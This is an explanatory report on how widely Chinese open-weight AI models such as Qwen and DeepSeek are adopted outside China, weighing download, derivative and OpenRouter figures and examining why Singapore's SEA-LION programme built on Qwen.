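# Why foreign governments and firms adopt Chinese open-weight AI models, and what they then depend on

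## What did the Stanford analysis say about adoption abroad?

Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers set in training that determine its output for a given input. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to a July 2026 analysis by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Government bodies and companies outside China now use these models or build their own on top of them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief from December 2025 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes this spread and cites Singapore's national AI programme, Huawei's cloud business in Africa and companies in the United States. How much these cases show depends on who runs the model and on whose computers.

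### An office that wants a chatbot

Suppose a town's housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions. It needs a language model, which some developer has trained on a vast amount of text. Training adjusts numbers called weights. *What are Weights?*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), describes the finished model as "a specific configuration of billions of these weight values". Engineers also call the weights parameters and measure a model's size by how many it has. Anyone with the file of weights and a large enough computer can run the model.

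The office could rent access to a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of GPT and Claude, let customers use their leading models only through their own services or those of their partners, and never give them the weights. The office's website would send each question through an API, a connection that carries software requests to a model running on someone else's computers, and show the tenant the answer. This takes no special hardware and little skill, but it requires the continued permission of the developer and the developer's government. Gordon (2026) recounts in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that in June 2026 American officials briefly cut off some users outside the United States, and foreign nationals, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

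Developers charge for API access by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, according to Gordon, or 3,750 answers of 200 words each. In July 2026, that much output cost $50 from Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Developers also charge for the text they receive, so a real bill would be higher. An office that buys the service from DeepSeek is still renting access to the model, and its tenants' questions go to computers that DeepSeek controls, even though DeepSeek also publishes the weights.

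With an open-weight model, the office can instead download the weights and handle inference itself, which means running the trained model to get answers. It then has to decide on hosting, meaning which computers will run the model. It could use a server in its basement, a domestic cloud company's machines or an Alibaba data centre. The weights would be identical in each case, but the choice would affect who could read the tenants' questions or switch the chatbot off.

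Open-weight models usually come without their training data. Many developers don't consider a model open-source without that data, as Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* So the office could change the model's behaviour but could not check what the model had learned from.

The office would probably want to alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, perhaps a few thousand of the office's past letters. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. The original is called the base model, and the altered version is a derivative model. If the best available model is too large for the office's server, engineers can use distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of the larger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek did this with R1, its 671-billion-parameter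 model of January 2025, training models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to imitate it. The base models for these came from Alibaba's Qwen family and from Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta, so some of DeepSeek's own releases are derivatives of American models.

### The Chinese developers

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen family of models. Its third generation ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters and covered 119 languages. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model matched much more expensive American models closely enough to shake the stock market. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, whose K3 version ranked fourth in the world in mid-July 2026 on an index cited by the Atlantic Council. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University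 and makes the GLM models. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, Egypt Independent reported.

The four are rivals with some shared owners. Alibaba and Tencent, another Chinese technology group, have both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai, and state entities have also invested in Z.ai. Of the four, only Alibaba runs a large cloud business. When a customer wants more than the model weights, DeepSeek and Z.ai have to work with other companies' data centres, which is why Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, sells access to another company's model.

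### Who wrote the brief, and from what

Caroline Meinhardt, a policy research manager at Stanford HAI, wrote the brief with AI governance researcher Sabina Nong; Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy; and computer science professors Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Manning. Stanford HAI's web page for the brief, *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), is dated 16 December 2025. The January 2026 date sometimes given for the findings is the date of press coverage such as The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

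Most of the brief is about the models themselves, which are well documented in public licences, technical reports and benchmark scores. It counts 22 releases from five Chinese developers that ranked above the best American open-weight model on 4 December 2025, on a leaderboard where users vote on pairs of answers. It warns that developers can game such rankings. To measure how widely the models have spread, the brief uses the numbers of downloads and derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where Chinese developers had by then narrowly overtaken American ones.

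Neither kind of count identifies adopters, meaning government bodies or companies outside China that use or build on a Chinese model. Anyone with a sufficiently powerful computer can run downloaded weights without telling anybody, so, as Meinhardt and colleagues write, "no central data source has the full picture". They report no surveys of adopters or interviews with them. Their information on named users comes from news articles and companies' marketing, and they give each case a sentence or less.

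### The named cases

The Stanford analysis uses Singapore as an example when discussing how Alibaba might earn money from models it gives away. It notes that the country's AI programme had recently chosen Qwen3 as the base for its "flagship" language model, and suggests that such government adoption may bring Alibaba's cloud platform more business from across Southeast Asia. The analysis presents the added business as conjecture, but the choice of Qwen3 is well documented. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) had reported it in November, and Alibaba Cloud published a statement from Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the body that builds the model, welcoming the collaboration. The word "flagship" slightly oversimplifies, since the Singaporean family of models also has versions built on Llama and two other non-Chinese bases, as GovInsider's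 *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* explains.

Meinhardt and colleagues write that Huawei "has marketed DeepSeek integration as part of its cloud offerings" in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. They link to two articles. The first, ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025), is an item from Huawei Cloud's press office about a workshop in Johannesburg. At the workshop, Huawei's speakers claimed "significant interest" from South African organisations, but their three success stories were all about Chinese companies, two AI start-ups and a travel company.

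The second article is a Bloomberg feature. Its opening scene, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Surge in Africa Reveals China's AI Power Grab* reproduces, describes a Huawei Cloud engineer presenting DeepSeek to African technology executives in Nairobi and states that Huawei bundles access to the model with its own storage and computing services. The notes to a companion podcast, Bloomberg's *Why African Startups Are Embracing DeepSeek*, describe the two Chinese companies as "pitching" to start-ups, although the title suggests that start-ups are already adopting the model. These sources establish that Huawei was promoting an offer, but not how many customers bought it. Even firm evidence that African start-ups use DeepSeek would not show that they bought it through Huawei, because a start-up can download the weights or use DeepSeek's API directly.

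The Decoder soon blurred this distinction. In the key points at the top of its article, it wrote that Huawei "distributes Deepseek across Africa", but further down it used the verb "marketing".

HP and AstraZeneca are the weakest of the examples. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they took both names from Alibaba's marketing materials, which list the companies as clients. The HP announcement (Alibaba Cloud, 2025), issued in July, covers a memorandum of understanding to put a small Qwen model of 3 billion parameters into the assistant on HP's computers in China. The partners said they would look at other Asia-Pacific markets later. Alibaba Cloud lists AstraZeneca under "United Kingdom", but it quotes the head of IT at AstraZeneca China, and the system, which runs on Alibaba's cloud, drafts reports on adverse drug reactions for China's medicines regulator. Both foreign companies are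 using a Chinese model for their business inside China, where they have local customers and rules to satisfy, so the examples are little evidence of what either would choose in London or California.

Meinhardt and colleagues make their boldest claim about American companies, which they say "are widely adopting Chinese open-weight models", from large technology companies to the most talked-about start-ups. They link to one article, The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source, Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025), which includes some real cases. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved his company's work to Kimi. But the evidence about the most talked-about start-ups comes from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who said he had "personally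 heard of" many such cases but named none, and from users' guesses about two coding tools whose makers did not reply to questions.

"Widely" therefore overstated the evidence cited in December 2025, though later reporting has given it more support. According to Gordon, by July 2026 Cursor, one of the two coding companies, had said that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi, and the heads of other well-known firms were talking openly about the Chinese models they used. Airbnb, by then facing questions from Congress, said it used "a limited number" of open models through approved American providers. AstraZeneca's arrangement is different, though both companies count as users of Qwen.

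### What open weights leave in place

The brief's main argument about dependence, which follows from that difference, is that having the weights does not by itself free a user from the model's maker. Meinhardt and colleagues hold that the degree of dependence varies with how many layers of technology the seller bundles together, from the underlying hardware to the model's training data and design.

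If the housing office downloads Qwen and runs it on its own server, Alibaba cannot see the tenants' questions or withdraw the copy. If it uses Alibaba's API, Alibaba handles every question, the data may physically go to China, and the service lasts only as long as Alibaba provides it. Huawei could supply the machines, storage, cloud software and model under one contract, which would make any one of them harder to replace. According to the Stanford analysis, many users will probably choose convenience and rely on the developers' apps, APIs and ready-made services. The analysis also points out that Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, have years of experience supplying networks and data centres to poorer countries, and so know how to sell such packages.

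However, the authors acknowledge that a Chinese model that is good enough and free to download reduces the need to rent from American companies. Whether an adopter becomes more independent overall, or just swaps an American supplier for a Chinese one, depends largely on how the model is hosted. The argument is persuasive as an account of how the technology works, but it is not a finding about particular users, since the authors cite no adopter that tried to leave a Chinese supplier and could not.

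Buyers of American AI can also become dependent on the seller. Many governments now want sovereign AI, meaning AI that no foreign state or company can withdraw or control, and American companies compete to sell it to them. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer under that name and concludes that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the seller. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that such an order could reach them. The paper also recommends more use of open-source AI, which for many buyers in 2026 would in practice mean looking at Chinese models.

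The 2025 brief thus lacked the evidence to answer two questions. The first is why adopters chose these models. Price, quality, permissive licences, support for local languages and fear of losing American access could all have played a part, and their relative importance could have differed between a ministry and a start-up. The second is whose computers and engineers those adopters now depend on, and whose decision to keep publishing new weights.

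## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used outside China?

By the main public counts, Chinese open-weight models led American ones in 2026 in downloads, new derivatives, and traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many different models. These counts don't include users' locations, so an unknown part of the lead is Chinese use of Chinese models. One large study separates users by country, but it covers only scientists. It found that authors with no visible link to China chose Chinese open-weight models about half as often as other open-weight models.

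### Downloads

Models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads of new models between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for models from American developers, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford brief wrongly describes these figures as shares of all downloads. The paper left out models created before August 2024 from this comparison because software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. One popular program, for example, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its own testing. The paper used the site's internal logs, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Its figures include image and speech models as well as language models.

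Longpre and colleagues recorded the countries of the models' developers, not of the people who downloaded them. Developers in China and the United States together accounted for only a third of downloads. Individuals with no stated affiliation accounted for 33.8%, and international or online groups for 23.8%. Some of these groups repackage other people's models to run on ordinary computers, and the largest, lmstudio-community, alone had 16.4% of downloads. When someone downloads such a group's compressed copy of Qwen, the download counts toward the group's share, not Alibaba's.

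A different way of counting gives a much bigger gap. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a ranking by the same project, with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. That ranking can't rest on the same deduplicated logs, because it gives China alone 2.7 billion downloads, while Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for the whole world since 2020. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41%. Much of the difference between that figure and the brief's 17.1% probably comes from the method rather than from a rapid rise over a few months.

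The brief's statement that Qwen passed Llama in downloads in September 2025 comes from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models. The project's fullest account, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), tracks about 1,500 language models and counts every request for a model's files, including repeats. By that count, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads when it took the lead, about half a percent more than Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama 476 million. All Chinese models together had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million.

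Repeat downloads matter most for small models, which developers load many times in automated tests. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with no more than 8 billion parameters each were downloaded as many times as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes only from their data up to July 2025, and nearly all of the Chinese lead arose after that. The lead grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. Unfiltered spikes would inflate the American figures too, though perhaps less, because Qwen has so many small models.

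The lead also depends on model size. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven size classes. In their snapshot of 23 May 2026, Chinese models came first in the two smallest classes and in the largest, where DeepSeek-R1 led, while American models came first in the four classes in between. In the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, compared with 4.4 million for the most popular Chinese model, a version of Qwen3.

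The most recent totals date from August 2026, when Hugging Face published a report on open models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, compared Alibaba's own figure of 3 billion downloads "in the past six months" with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These figures aren't directly comparable because, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope. Hugging Face's 2026 figure for Qwen is about 2.045 billion, which is still nearly five times Google's total.

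Qwen's download count is a poor measure of how many people use it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. Programs, rather than people, must have made most of those downloads.

Downloads can also understate use. If the housing office downloads Qwen to its server once, Hugging Face records one download, however many tenants use the chatbot. A cloud company may likewise serve all its customers from one copy.

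### Derivative models

Developers who publish a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can tag the base model they used. Lambert and Brand use these tags to count derivatives, including only those with more than five downloads and excluding copies that merely convert a model to another file format. The brief's figure that 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 had a Chinese base comes from their data. By February 2026 the Chinese share was 70%, nearly all of it Qwen, while the European share had fallen from a peak of 58% to 4%.

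A published derivative is better evidence of deliberate choice than a download, since somebody had to pick a base model and work on it. But the five-download threshold is low, and Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that met it. A published derivative may also have no users beyond its author, and the count excludes any version that an office keeps private.

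Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 new ones every day. Rai reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The two sources may define a derivative differently or cover different sites. Under any broad definition, many derivatives are conversions that let a model run on a laptop. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one popular format, of which Qwen's own team published 54.

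None of these totals distinguishes a national programme from a student's weekend project. Telling them apart means checking individual models for a developer's statement or documentation that names the base model. AI Singapore has named Qwen3 as a base, and Cursor has named Kimi. According to The AI Wire's summary, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models. The summary names none of these releases, so the claim needs checking and can't support a list of adopters. If it is right, though, some models counted as American in the download figures were built on Chinese ones.

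### Traffic through OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures are a closer measure of use because they count the tokens that models process. The service gives customers one connection to many developers' models, both open and closed. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly figures for the ten busiest open models. Among these, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that Llama had dropped out of the top ten.

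By November 2026 Chinese models led on OpenRouter as a whole, even with closed models included. The platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111.16 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and processed 19.21 trillion, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), written for the state-run site China.org.cn. Less-used models handled the remaining 38%, which neither article breaks down by country. One cheap DeepSeek model accounted for more than half of the Chinese total.

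Token counts are an imperfect measure of how many people use a model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to agents, up from 19% a year earlier. Agents are programs that call a model many times to finish one task and reread their own work each time. One company running a few agents can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions, and it has a strong incentive to use the cheapest model that can do the work.

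On the available figures, Chinese models lead in volume, but an American model leads in the category where customers spend the most. On OpenRouter that category is programming, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, came second with 10.1%, according to 陈.

OpenRouter also covers only its own customers. Its data omit a bank that buys GPT directly from OpenAI, or a ministry that runs Qwen in its own data centre. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the data, partly because they over-represent models that have no API elsewhere. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models quickly. A model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the open-model tokens by January, which suggests that many of these customers have no strong tie to any one developer, Chinese or American.

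### Users outside China

Scientific papers give a better view of who the users are, because authors usually say which model they used and where they work. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then filtered out papers that only mentioned a model or used one just to help with the writing. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used a model in their research.

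Dunivin focuses mainly on papers that use only one family of models, since a paper that compares twenty models doesn't show which one its authors prefer. In 2026, 44.2% of these papers used GPT, 22% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama. Dunivin then split the papers by the affiliations and names of their first and last authors, and adjusted for date and research field. Of the papers with an author at a Chinese institution, 37.1% used a Chinese open-weight model. Of those with no visible link to China, 9.2% did, up from 0.3% in 2023.

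Scientists without a Chinese link still preferred non-Chinese open-weight models, which 18.5% of their papers used. The remaining papers, over 70%, used closed models. Chinese models appear to lead other open-weight models overwhelmingly on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, but they had not taken the lead in this group by mid-2026, even after its use of them grew about thirtyfold in three years.

These percentages are probably somewhat low. Dunivin could find an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 82% of all papers that used closed models, so Qwen papers are underrepresented in the comparison. Papers also appear months after the work, and the models in them are often a generation old. Scientists may not be typical users. A researcher usually needs a model for one project, while a company running a chatbot for years may care much more about the price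 per token. No comparable study exists for companies, and download counts can't substitute for one. Some Chinese users get their models from ModelScope, so Hugging Face's audience may be more foreign than Qwen's users as a whole, but nobody knows by how much.

### Governments

Download counts are nearly useless for measuring government use. A ministry's download looks like anyone else's, and a ministry that cares about security is especially likely to download a model once, keep it on its own machines and publish nothing. If a ministry instead buys a finished service from a contractor, its officials may not know which model the service uses.

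In their Stanford brief, Meinhardt and colleagues give only one count of government bodies, which comes from a March 2025 report rather than platform data. According to that report, at least 72 local government agencies in China had built DeepSeek into their systems. Outside China, the brief names one government programme, Singapore's. Meinhardt and colleagues also argue that researchers need to look beyond Hugging Face data and find out who controls the hardware and software used to run a model as a service.

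Singapore's government has publicly built on a Chinese model. The growth in downloads of Chinese models doesn't show that many other governments have done the same, because programmers and their automated tests could account for all of it. Nor does the short list of known cases prove that governments are avoiding these models. Better evidence would have to come from procurement records, a model's published documentation or a statement by the agency using it.

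## Why did Singapore's national AI programme build on Qwen?

AI Singapore has explained why it builds on other developers' models, but it has said little about why it picked Qwen. Its documentation mentions Qwen3's reasoning and support for more than 100 languages, and Alibaba supplied technical help. Qwen is one of five outside models AI Singapore has built on since 2024. In September 2026 it published models built on Nvidia's Nemotron instead.

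### From a home-grown model to other developers' bases

AI Singapore, a national research programme, started SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) in 2023 because the leading models handled the region's languages badly. In a test described in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, researchers gave ChatGPT 30 sentences to translate. It got 28 right from Indonesian into English, 19 from English into Indonesian, and none from English into Sundanese, a language of western Java.

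A S$70 million government programme, worth about US$51 million by TechNode's conversion, funds SEA-LION and MERaLiON, a second family of models that works with speech. The Infocomm Media Development Authority puts training local researchers and engineers first among the programme's aims on its official page, *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. Ministers have not presented SEA-LION as a rival to GPT or Claude. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in November 2025 that it was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" (*Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*).

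Singapore initially aimed for independence. In December 2023, it cited a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs" (large language models), according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. AI Singapore trained the first version, which appeared that month, from scratch on one trillion tokens and made its own tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens. The Carnegie paper reports that about 13% of the training data was in Southeast Asian languages, compared with less than 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2.

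Copyright was a key reason AI Singapore trained its early model from scratch. It wanted to use only non-copyrighted sources, which it couldn't have ensured with a base model whose training data was unpublished. NVIDIA lists the early model's architecture as MPT, a design published by the American company MosaicML, so the model still wasn't wholly Singaporean.

AI Singapore gave up control over the training data in 2024, when it built version 2 on Llama 3. It has built its main models on other organisations' base models ever since.

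| Version | Date | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | None (trained from scratch) |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (American) |
| 3 and 3.5 | 2024–25 | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 (both American) |
| 4 | Late 2025 to February 2026 | Gemma 3 (American), Qwen3 (Chinese), Apertus (Swiss) |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 (Chinese), Gemma 4 (American) |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (American) |

Singapore was not early in turning to Qwen. According to the Carnegie paper, a quarter of the new Southeast Asian models in 2024 were built on Chinese models, specifically Qwen.

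### How AI Singapore made Qwen-SEA-LION-v4

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore describes its own work building on that model in the model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025).

AI Singapore began with continued pre-training, which repeats the original training process on new text. The model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. AI Singapore used about 100 billion tokens from SEA-Pile v2, its collection of more than a trillion tokens in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. This was less than 0.3% of the number Alibaba had already used to train the model.

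A model at this stage can continue a text but may not answer a question helpfully. AI Singapore therefore fine-tuned it on about 8 million pairs of questions and answers, some from open-source collections and some machine-generated. It then merged several versions of the model into one by combining their weights. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the paper on version 3, explains that merging helps to restore abilities that further training has eroded.

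Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), credits Alibaba with the base model and technical support for the later stages of training, and AI Singapore with the regional data, optimisation and testing. Neither the announcement nor the model card mentions whose computers ran the training or whether either organisation paid the other.

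Alibaba Cloud also advertised that the model could run on a consumer laptop with 32 GB of memory. Its 32 billion weights take up 64 GB at the usual 16 bits each, and at 8 bits they would still fill the memory completely, so the claim must refer to the version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which takes about 16 GB. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* calls laptop use critical for the region, because many small companies there have no access to clusters of specialised chips. Google DeepMind's *SEA-LION v4 is an open multimodal model trained for Southeast Asian languages* makes the same claim for the version built on Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, so laptop use doesn't set Qwen apart from its rivals.

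### How much computing a base saves

Engineers estimate the computing needed for training with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights. For the continued pre-training of Qwen3-32B, the rule gives

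6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations.

Suppose that each GPU, the type of chip that does this work, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100. Training on 100 billion tokens would then take about 13,300 GPU-hours, or under nine days on a cluster of 64 GPUs. Alibaba trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many. Repeating that training would take 4.8 million GPU-hours, or about eight and a half years on the same cluster.

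AI Singapore's earlier training runs suggest that the assumed speed is optimistic. For version 3, Ng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on 200 billion tokens each, using 64 H100s across eight Amazon machines. The rule predicts about 6,700 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7,500 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. The runs took six and ten days, or roughly 9,200 and 15,400 GPU-hours. If the Qwen run was similarly inefficient, it took between 18,000 and 27,000 GPU-hours. The factor of 360 would change only if Alibaba used its chips more or less efficiently than AI Singapore did.

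At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, 13,300 hours cost about $40,000 and 4.8 million hours about $14 million. The larger sum is over a quarter of the whole programme's budget, but a rich government could afford it. The estimate covers only the computing for the final run. It omits the fine-tuning, which for version 3 added roughly a tenth to the GPU-hours, and all the trial runs before a successful one. It also omits staff, testing, and collecting and cleaning the text. Singapore would have to find 36 trillion usable tokens, and its own regional collection has a little over one trillion.

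Comparing the Qwen adaptation with an exact repeat of Qwen3's training also overstates the computing a purely regional model would need. Training a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch on one trillion tokens, as much text as version 1 had, would take only ten times as much computing as the adaptation. The result would probably be much weaker than Qwen3, since it would be trained on one thirty-sixth as much text. It would also become outdated quickly, as any base model does. AI Singapore had moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 by May 2026.

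### The SEA-HELM test

In November 2025 Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 ranked first on SEA-HELM among open-source models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. SEA-HELM, the Southeast Asian Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a set of tests that AI Singapore develops with native speakers of the region's languages. The tasks include translating, summarising, detecting toxic language and choosing a culturally suitable response to an everyday situation in the Philippines. The testers write the prompts in the language being tested and, because a model's answers vary, run each model eight times.

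Two parts of the test measure how well a model works as an assistant. One gives it instructions that are easy to check, such as beginning the answer with a certain word, and fails any answer in the wrong language. The other tests it in a short conversation. The testers compared its replies with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and also used GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the ranking of a Chinese-based model depended partly on an American model's judgments.

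The first-place ranking deserves some caution because the test comes from the model's own developer, though the leaderboard is public and includes many outside models. The ranking also doesn't show how much AI Singapore had improved Qwen3. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) noted in *OpenSeal*, a paper on a different Southeast Asian model, that no technical report on version 4 had appeared.

For version 3, AI Singapore's training raised Llama's average score on an earlier edition of the test from 41.48 to 61.84, and Gemma's from 55.33 to 69.35. Gemma was ahead both before and after the training, so the choice of base model mattered.

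### Why Gemma, and why Qwen

AI Singapore has explained its choice of Gemma more fully than its choice of Qwen. Ng and colleagues write that they chose Gemma 2 because it performed best on multilingual tests. For example, it scored 52.28 on tasks in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages, compared with 21.03 for a Qwen2.5 model of similar size and 15.40 for Llama 3.1.

In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, gave a more technical reason for using Gemma. He said its tokenizer "performs better when applied to the languages we have in our region". A tokenizer designed mainly for English may break a Tamil word into many small fragments. The model then needs more computation to read the same sentence and can process less text at once. Gemma's 9-billion-parameter size also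 suited a region where many users can't run larger models.

According to Google DeepMind, AI Singapore chose Gemma 3 for version 4 because it handles images as well as text, covers many languages and is a manageable size. The team also found that the tokenizer needed no changes. Google's engineers helped with the training, which ran on Google's cloud. This account comes from a company promoting its product, as did the November announcement about Qwen, but it at least addresses why AI Singapore picked the model.

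The published reasons for Qwen are more general. In its model card, AI Singapore calls Qwen3 "a strong foundation" that supports over 100 languages and has advanced reasoning. Leslie Teo, who leads the team, said in Alibaba Cloud's announcement that the collaboration would help give developers, companies and public institutions AI that was "open, affordable, and locally relevant". These reasons would apply equally to Gemma. IMDA explains only the general approach of building on the best open models "like Gemma, Llama and Qwen" and inheriting their strengths. Tan gave a speech four days after the Qwen announcement and did not mention Qwen or Alibaba.

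Other likely reasons are inferred. One is that Qwen had improved. AI Singapore passed over Qwen2.5 as a base for version 3, when Qwen2.5 scored well below Gemma, but the model it later built on Qwen3 ranked first in its class. The Qwen and Gemma models in version 4 may also have had different strengths, since Google DeepMind reports that the Gemma model ranked fourth of 55 models overall but first for Tamil and Filipino. Neither model's ranking is precisely dated, so they may not describe the same leaderboard.

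The team had also already worked with Qwen. For version 3, Ng and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model and a Gemma model to generate about 5 million fine-tuning examples in Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION was therefore fine-tuned partly on text from a Chinese model before any version was built on one.

Alibaba's technical support may have made the choice easier, as Google's did for Gemma. The licence probably helped too. AI Singapore lists it on the main model card as Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use. However, its copy of the card on Ollama, a service for running models locally, refers to Qwen's terms of service instead. No statement published at the time mentions a fear of losing access to American models, and AI Singapore was building on one in the same months.

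The tokenizer cannot have been decisive. Alibaba Cloud presented the new model's method of splitting text, byte-pair encoding, as an upgrade, and Computer Weekly reported that it would handle Thai and Burmese script better. But AI Singapore kept the tokenizer that came with Qwen3, and neither article compares it with Gemma's. In September 2026 AI Singapore accepted Nemotron's tokenizer, knowing that it was poor for some of the programme's languages. Its technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), shows that this tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did.

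### Does Singapore rely on Qwen?

AI Singapore dropped Llama from SEA-LION, publishing no version 4 model based on it. It switched to Qwen but also continued to use Gemma, which it had used alongside Llama in version 3. Some news headlines left out Gemma. In November 2025, TechNode's headline reported that Singapore had dropped Meta and switched to Qwen. The following July, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) still described SEA-LION in its headline as swapping Llama for Qwen.

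AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* gives the full list of version 4 models, which has 17 entries, many of them compressed copies. Eight use Gemma, seven use Qwen and two use Apertus. The Apertus version has 8 billion parameters and dates from February 2026, according to Featherless AI's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, told GovInsider early in 2026 that the team would expand its "multi-architectural strategy" in the coming months.

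AI Singapore also appears to have put more computing into Gemma. Nguyen, Qorib and Ng report that it trained the Gemma version on about 500 billion further tokens in 11 languages, including English and Chinese, and the Qwen version on 100 billion in seven. By the rule of six, Gemma's training took about four times as many operations. But users downloaded the Qwen versions more, about 4,800 times in a month in mid-2026 by the counts in the list, compared with about 2,300 for the Gemma versions and fewer than 500 for the Apertus versions. These numbers are so small that one busy project could have changed the order.

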